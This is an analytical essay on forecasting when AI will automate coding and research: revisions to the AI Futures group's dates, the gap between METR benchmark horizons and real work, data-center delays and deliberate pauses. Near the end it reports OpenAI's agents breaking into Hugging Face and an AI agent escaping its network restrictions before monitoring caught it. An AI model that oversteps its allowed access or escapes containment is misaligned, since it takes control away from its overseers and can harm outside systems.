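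The third measure is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected a slowdown, so here too they adjusted the trend by judgment and used five- to sevenfold a year.

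All three measures gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three and they all use the same model of computing growth. The group conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they might have unconsciously favored their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

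The August medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. All three dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government paused development, the dates would be too early, but that wouldn't show that the model was wrong.

Lifland set his date later than his model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had done the same in 2025, when his model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder and he said 2030, and he thought the later date had held up better. This is a kind of correction for lateness, but it is based on errors in forecasting models rather than project overruns. Halstead made something closer to a schedule correction. He worried that AI research has more sequential steps than the model includes, so he added a 25 percent chance that a six-month minimum applies to the stretch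 from Automated Coder to AGI.

### A jump in November

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed the dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company with one would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of one arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

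The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. In August, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4 percent even under Kokotajlo's version of the model.

They checked the new date with several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run) gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does gave late 2027, and employees' reports of how much faster they work gave mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the full model's median was February 2027.

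The definition of the milestone stayed the same this time, so the shift came from the measured pace and how the group interpreted it. Lifland also dropped his extra caution: in August he had expected an Automated Coder in 2030, and he now expected an automated researcher, which should be harder to build, about three years before that. The group published in a hurry, warned of possible errors and hadn't worked out why the old model had failed, so the February date in particular deserves some suspicion.

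| Update | What changed | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Shape of the curve (diminishing returns) | Up to 13 months later |
| April 2026 | Trend (Kokotajlo's doubling time) | Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of an 18-month shift earlier |
| April 2026 | Threshold (Kokotajlo's required horizon) | The rest of that shift |
| August 2026 | Measure and threshold together | Kokotajlo and Lifland about half a year earlier |
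| November 2026 | Trend (measured pace of AI research) | A year or more earlier |

### Minutes at work, hours on the benchmark

Eleven days after that forecast, the writer Ramez Naam criticized the conversion step in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared benchmark horizons with AI's performance on tasks that researchers at OpenAI and Google actually give it. He found that, at 80 percent reliability, the benchmark horizon was 33 times the horizon on real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. He also argued that the gap was growing.

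He estimated the benchmark horizons in his comparison by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR horizon. He also gives larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, but these compare each company's work with the best horizon in the whole field, which he put at 26.7 hours on September 1. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

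OpenAI's figures allow a check. In November OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes. One can fit METR's success curve to them, placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a doubling scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
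|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

OpenAI's data support Naam on the 80 percent horizon, which comes out close to his 12 minutes and barely grew in seven months. But the 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold over the same period, doubling about every five months, not far from the pace on METR's tasks. Whether real-world performance is falling behind the benchmark therefore depends heavily on the success rate required. The calculation is rough, because this curve fits any two points perfectly and the 80 percent figure is for tasks much shorter than any in the data.

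An 80 percent horizon is also a strict standard for everyday work. METR mostly uses tasks that at least one person has completed, while researchers may ask for things that nobody could do. If more than a fifth of their requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80 percent. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum, along with the possibilities that the Epoch index is the wrong measure and that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies.

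An agent's success rate depends on the kind of task as well as its length. EconoTimes gives OpenAI's success rates as 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If researchers give harder tasks to better agents, the success rate will understate how much the agents have improved.

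The ratio for Google is Naam's own estimate, but the company's account of its research is also restrained. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that humans remain involved even where AI has automated some components.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a much smaller gap, with time horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and the difference not growing rapidly. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, it puts the 50 percent horizon around 20 times longer than METR's. The 50 percent horizons implied by OpenAI's data fall between the two views. They are 14 and 18 times shorter than the best horizons reported at about the same times, which were 12 hours in February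 and a working week in September.

METR has begun to test work that AI does worse on. The update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that need judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies can train AI by trial and error on work that a computer can check, which may be why AI improves faster on such work.

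### What a 33-fold gap does to a date

Suppose Naam is right about the size of the gap but it stays constant. Real-work horizons then double as quickly as benchmark horizons and reach every level later, by

4.3 × log₂(33) ≈ 22 months.

For Google's ratio of 41 the delay is 23 months. A two- or threefold gap, as Redwood Research estimates, costs only four to seven.

A widening gap would also slow the growth of real-work horizons. Suppose benchmark horizons double every 4.3 months, or 2.8 times a year, and the gap doubles once a year. Real-work horizons then double only 1.8 times a year, or once every 6.7 months. Starting from 12 minutes in October 2026, the real-work horizon at 80 percent reliability would reach a working month in April 2030 with a constant gap and in March 2032 with a widening one. The difference grows for later milestones, so whether the gap is widening matters more for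 AGI forecasts than its present size.

METR's older data, which Jurkovic used in 2025, give a similar lag directly in months. On tasks shorter than an hour, the best model did about as well on messy tasks as models had done on tidy ones 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the lag was 7 months. The samples were small, but these lags are roughly similar in size to a 22-month delay and much less alarming than "33 times" sounds.

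### How much the forecasters had already allowed for

A forecaster should add the 22 months only if she hasn't already allowed for the gap in her threshold. Lifland allowed for it in his 2025 threshold by multiplying six months of real work by 20. Raising the multiplier to 33 would delay his date by about three months.

Kokotajlo's newer threshold of one year leaves less room for error. If benchmark horizons are 33 times too long, a one-year horizon on the benchmark corresponds to about 60 hours of real work, or a week and a half. His forecast then depends on either a company being able to dismiss its engineers once AI reliably handles tasks of that length, or the gap shrinking before then. Either is possible, the first because many engineers rarely work on a single task for longer than that.

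Naam's criticism applies less to the group's more recent forecasts, because the group gave coding uplift the most weight in August and relied mainly on the pace of research in November. If AI fails at messy work, it helps engineers less, and a good measurement of uplift will be lower. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead similarly thought that models' poor judgment and imperfect alignment had already held uplift down, and that uplift could still slow if those weaknesses improve more slowly than technical skill.

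But the fastest uplift figures come from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the group thinks employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data on its internal work as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's success rates by task length would show whether its models no longer show the gap or its employees are too optimistic.

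## When does a field-wide trend depend on single projects?

Every point on a time-horizon chart comes from a model that some company trained on particular chips in a particular data center. Before training could start, other companies had to build the chip factory, build the data center and connect it to power. These are all planned projects, so schedule corrections apply to them.

A field-wide trend already reflects the usual project delays, but an unusual delay can still slow it. How much it slows depends on how much of the field's next advance relies on the late project.

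### How a delay reaches the curve

AI improves partly because companies use more computing power and partly because better algorithms get more out of it. Suppose that the two contribute equally, and that late data centers halve the growth of computing power for one year. Progress that year runs at

½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾

of its normal pace. The year brings nine months' worth of progress, so later points on the curve arrive three months late. The hypothetical analyst's date moves from June 2029 to September 2029. Multiplying her whole wait by one and a half would have moved it to September 2030.

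The equal split is only a convenient assumption. The computing power used in training doubles every 5.3 months, or about 2.3 times a year. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needs for a given performance about every 8 months, which is equivalent to another 1.5 doublings a year. On these figures, computing power supplies about 60 percent of progress, and halving its growth for a year delays progress by 3.6 months. Their range for algorithms, 5 to 14 months, gives a delay of 2.9 to 4.4 months.

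More recent evidence points to a smaller share for computing power, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's progress at about twice its earlier pace, and METR doesn't think faster growth in training compute explains the change. If computing power contributes as much as before while total progress has doubled, its share falls from 60 to 30 percent. The same shortfall then sets progress back by 1.8 months.

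However, late data centers also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

Suppose research computing normally grows as fast as training compute. After a year at half that growth, a company has less than half the research computing it planned for, which slows its software progress by about 30 percent. With the 60 percent share, this adds about three weeks to the 3.6 months, and the loss continues until the company catches up.

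A single late building rarely halves the growth of computing power. Suppose that computing power should triple in a year, that all the new capacity comes from sites of equal size, and that one of them opens a year late. If computing power supplies half of progress, the curve is behind by these amounts at the end of the year:

| Number of new sites | Growth in computing power with one site late | Delay to the curve |
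|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 6 months |
| 2 | 2-fold | 2.2 months |
| 10 | 2.8-fold | 11 days |

Delays at individual sites average out across the field only if they are independent. Ten data centers waiting for the same kind of electrical transformer could all be late.

### Lithography and fusion

Chipmakers print circuits with light, and a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Around 2000 they expected to replace their 193-nanometer light with 13.5-nanometer extreme ultraviolet light within five to seven years. Engineers struggled to make the new light source bright enough, and chips printed with it reached volume production only around 2019.

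Chip density kept rising anyway. Engineers put water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image, printed single layers in several passes, and changed the shape of the transistor. An Intel processor from late 2007 had about 3.8 million transistors per square millimeter. Apple's A12 phone chip, which TSMC made in 2018 without extreme ultraviolet light, had about 83 million. The comparison is rough because they are different kinds of chip, but it implies that density doubled about every two and a half years.

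The workarounds had their own delays. One generation of Intel chips, which relied heavily on repeated printing, was planned for about 2016 but didn't ship in volume until 2019. By then TSMC was already selling chips of similar density, so the delay affected Intel's customers much more than it affected the trend.

In fusion, by contrast, a steady trend stopped in the 1990s. Researchers measure performance by the triple product of a plasma's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. In tokamaks, which are doughnut-shaped magnetic machines, the record doubled about every two years from the late 1960s to the mid-1990s. Japan's JT-60U then reached roughly half of what a plasma needs to keep itself hot. If the trend had continued, a tokamak would have made the last doubling in the late 1990s, but none beat the record for at least the next 25 years.

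Tokamaks tend to work better when they are larger, and the next one, ITER, had to be so large that governments pooled their money to build it. They began designing it in 1988, decided a decade later that it cost too much, and shrank it. When they signed the construction agreement in 2006, they expected it to start up in 2016. The project's 2024 plan has research beginning in 2034, with a more complete machine than earlier plans had for the first tests. The wait has grown from 10 years to 28. About one in nine of Flyvbjerg's noticeably late computing projects would exceed that overrun.

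Lack of money also slowed fusion research, and the United States closed its largest tokamak in 1997. But progress continued on projects that didn't depend on ITER. In December 2022, researchers at a laser facility in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than the laser had put in, and private companies are now building smaller tokamaks with stronger magnets.

A late project slows a trend most when the field has few other independent ways to take the next step. In AI, the number of alternatives varies across the supply chain. Dozens of companies build data centers, but TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, which chipmakers once worked without. A long interruption at either company would resemble ITER's delays more than a delay at one data center.

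New chip factories could provide alternatives, but their schedules change too. In 2022 Intel announced a factory in Ohio that would start production in 2025. In 2025 it moved the date to 2030 or 2031, partly to match its spending to demand. TSMC planned to open its first Arizona factory in 2024 and warned in 2023 that the opening would slip to 2025, but it started volume production at the end of 2024.

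Competition between AI labs partly protects the trend from delays at any one lab. The trend follows the best model from any lab, so if the leader's next model is six months late but a rival can match it two months after the planned date, the trend is delayed by only two months. Competition also makes it harder for labs to slow down on purpose. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, but that the labs may find it difficult to agree on one.

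### Data centers in 2026

In April 2026 several news outlets reported that half of the data-center capacity due in the United States that year would be late or canceled. They drew on a Bloomberg article based on figures from the research firm Sightline Climate. About 12 gigawatts were due, and only about 5 were under construction.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, object that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts. They also argue that much of the supposedly late capacity was never realistic. One company announced a 5-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts due in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. The three work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose forecast for the end of 2026 changed over six months by about 1 percent for data centers that the biggest cloud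 companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for space in centers run by others.

SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so it has an interest in defending it. A steady forecast also doesn't mean that developers meet their dates, because SemiAnalysis has already corrected their schedules by substituting its own estimates of how long construction takes.

The delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe are substantial:

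| Project | Promise | What happened | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | First 50 megawatts in 4 months | Took an estimated 10 to 11 months | Late equipment, slow installation |
| Core Scientific, including Denton, Texas | 250 megawatts by the end of 2025 | Several Denton buildings still had no cooling equipment in late October | Permits, redesign for new chips, weather |
| Oracle and STACK, New Mexico | Delivery in the first half of 2027 | SemiAnalysis expects power in 2029 | Gas pipeline, permits, local opposition |

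The New Jersey site took about 2.6 times as long as planned, though Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider it fast for the industry. Core Scientific was building for the cloud company CoreWeave, which had other sites on schedule. SemiAnalysis therefore still expected CoreWeave to have 1.7 gigawatts running by the end of 2026, matching the company's guidance.

The New Mexico site has fewer alternatives. Oracle gave up on gas turbines after trouble with air-pollution permits and switched to fuel cells, but the fuel cells need gas from the same unbuilt pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) reports that Oracle warned others on the project in September that power might come late, but kept its opening date.

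정 also cites a count of at least 47 large American projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that failed to win approval, in 2026. Nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing how many projects stayed on schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports on a satellite analysis that found about 40 percent of sites at risk of delay. The analysis also projected delays of more than three months for major projects involving Microsoft and OpenAI, which the companies deny.

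Shared causes of delay are more worrying for the trend than the number of late sites. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports shortages of skilled labor and equipment, which can delay many sites at once. Developers have responded partly by using technologies they once thought too unwieldy.

The trend in the capacity of the largest AI data center already depends on a few construction projects. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives a doubling time of seven months, but Epoch AI expects no site much bigger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects the trend to recover around the end of that year, when Meta's Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids are due. If both were a year late, the largest site's capacity could stay almost flat until late 2028. A forecaster extending this trend should therefore check the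 construction schedules. The total computing power available for AI could still grow quickly, since companies can spread work across several sites.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A trend's slope can also leave out a factor that speeds up progress. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far that AI itself is such a factor. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3 times.

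The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

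METR acknowledges that the speed-up may also be limited to tasks with clear answers. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that AI could not yet make very significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

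METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues used this guess to derive the 1.7-fold speed-up behind their November forecast of an automated researcher in 2027. Taking 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

Tadepalli thinks AI's share is below 50 percent. He argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more computers for their experiments, so part of the gain should be credited to those computers. In Greenblatt's formula, if research labor and research computing grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by 0.55 gives AI a share of 44 percent.

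If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration depends on data centers opening on time. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but it was assessing one company with plenty of money. A general shortage of computing power could still slow progress.

Forecasters disagree about how much to change their dates. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, which requires that the pace has doubled and that AI could plausibly explain the doubling. Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

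If the whole field sped up by a factor of 1.4 from December 2026, the analyst's wait of 917 days would fall to 655, and her date would move from June 2029 to September 2028. A factor of two would give March 2028. But she should check which models her slope already includes. Time horizons now reportedly double every 3.6 months, which is only about 1.2 times as fast as the 4.3 months in the trend she used. If she switched to 3.6 months and then halved it because of METR's finding, she would count some of the same acceleration twice.

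Trends can also steepen for reasons other than AI research assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures by April, and attributed the speedup to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

### Deliberate pauses

Past trends also include almost no deliberate pauses. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, and later discussed the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

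An AI agent escaped its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one, and warned that it might pause training again.

The halt lasted 11 days, but abandoning the run may have delayed OpenAI by longer. If the run had already taken six weeks, for example, the company would have to repeat six weeks of training. The delay to the field's trend would be shorter, because other labs could carry on.

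A pause by every leading lab would remove that protection. Suppose they all stopped work on new models and algorithms for six months while builders kept putting up data centers. When work resumed, the labs would have the computers they had expected to have by then. If computing power accounts for 60 percent of progress and the labs could use the new machines at once, they would lose only 2.4 months of progress, the other 40 percent of six months. If they needed time to restart, they could lose the full six months.

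One company's short pauses aren't enough to estimate how likely a longer pause is or how long it would last. A forecaster can give a date that assumes no pause, as the AI Futures group does, and separately estimate the chance and length of one. Overruns on late construction projects don't help with either estimate, because a pause depends on what companies and governments decide to do.
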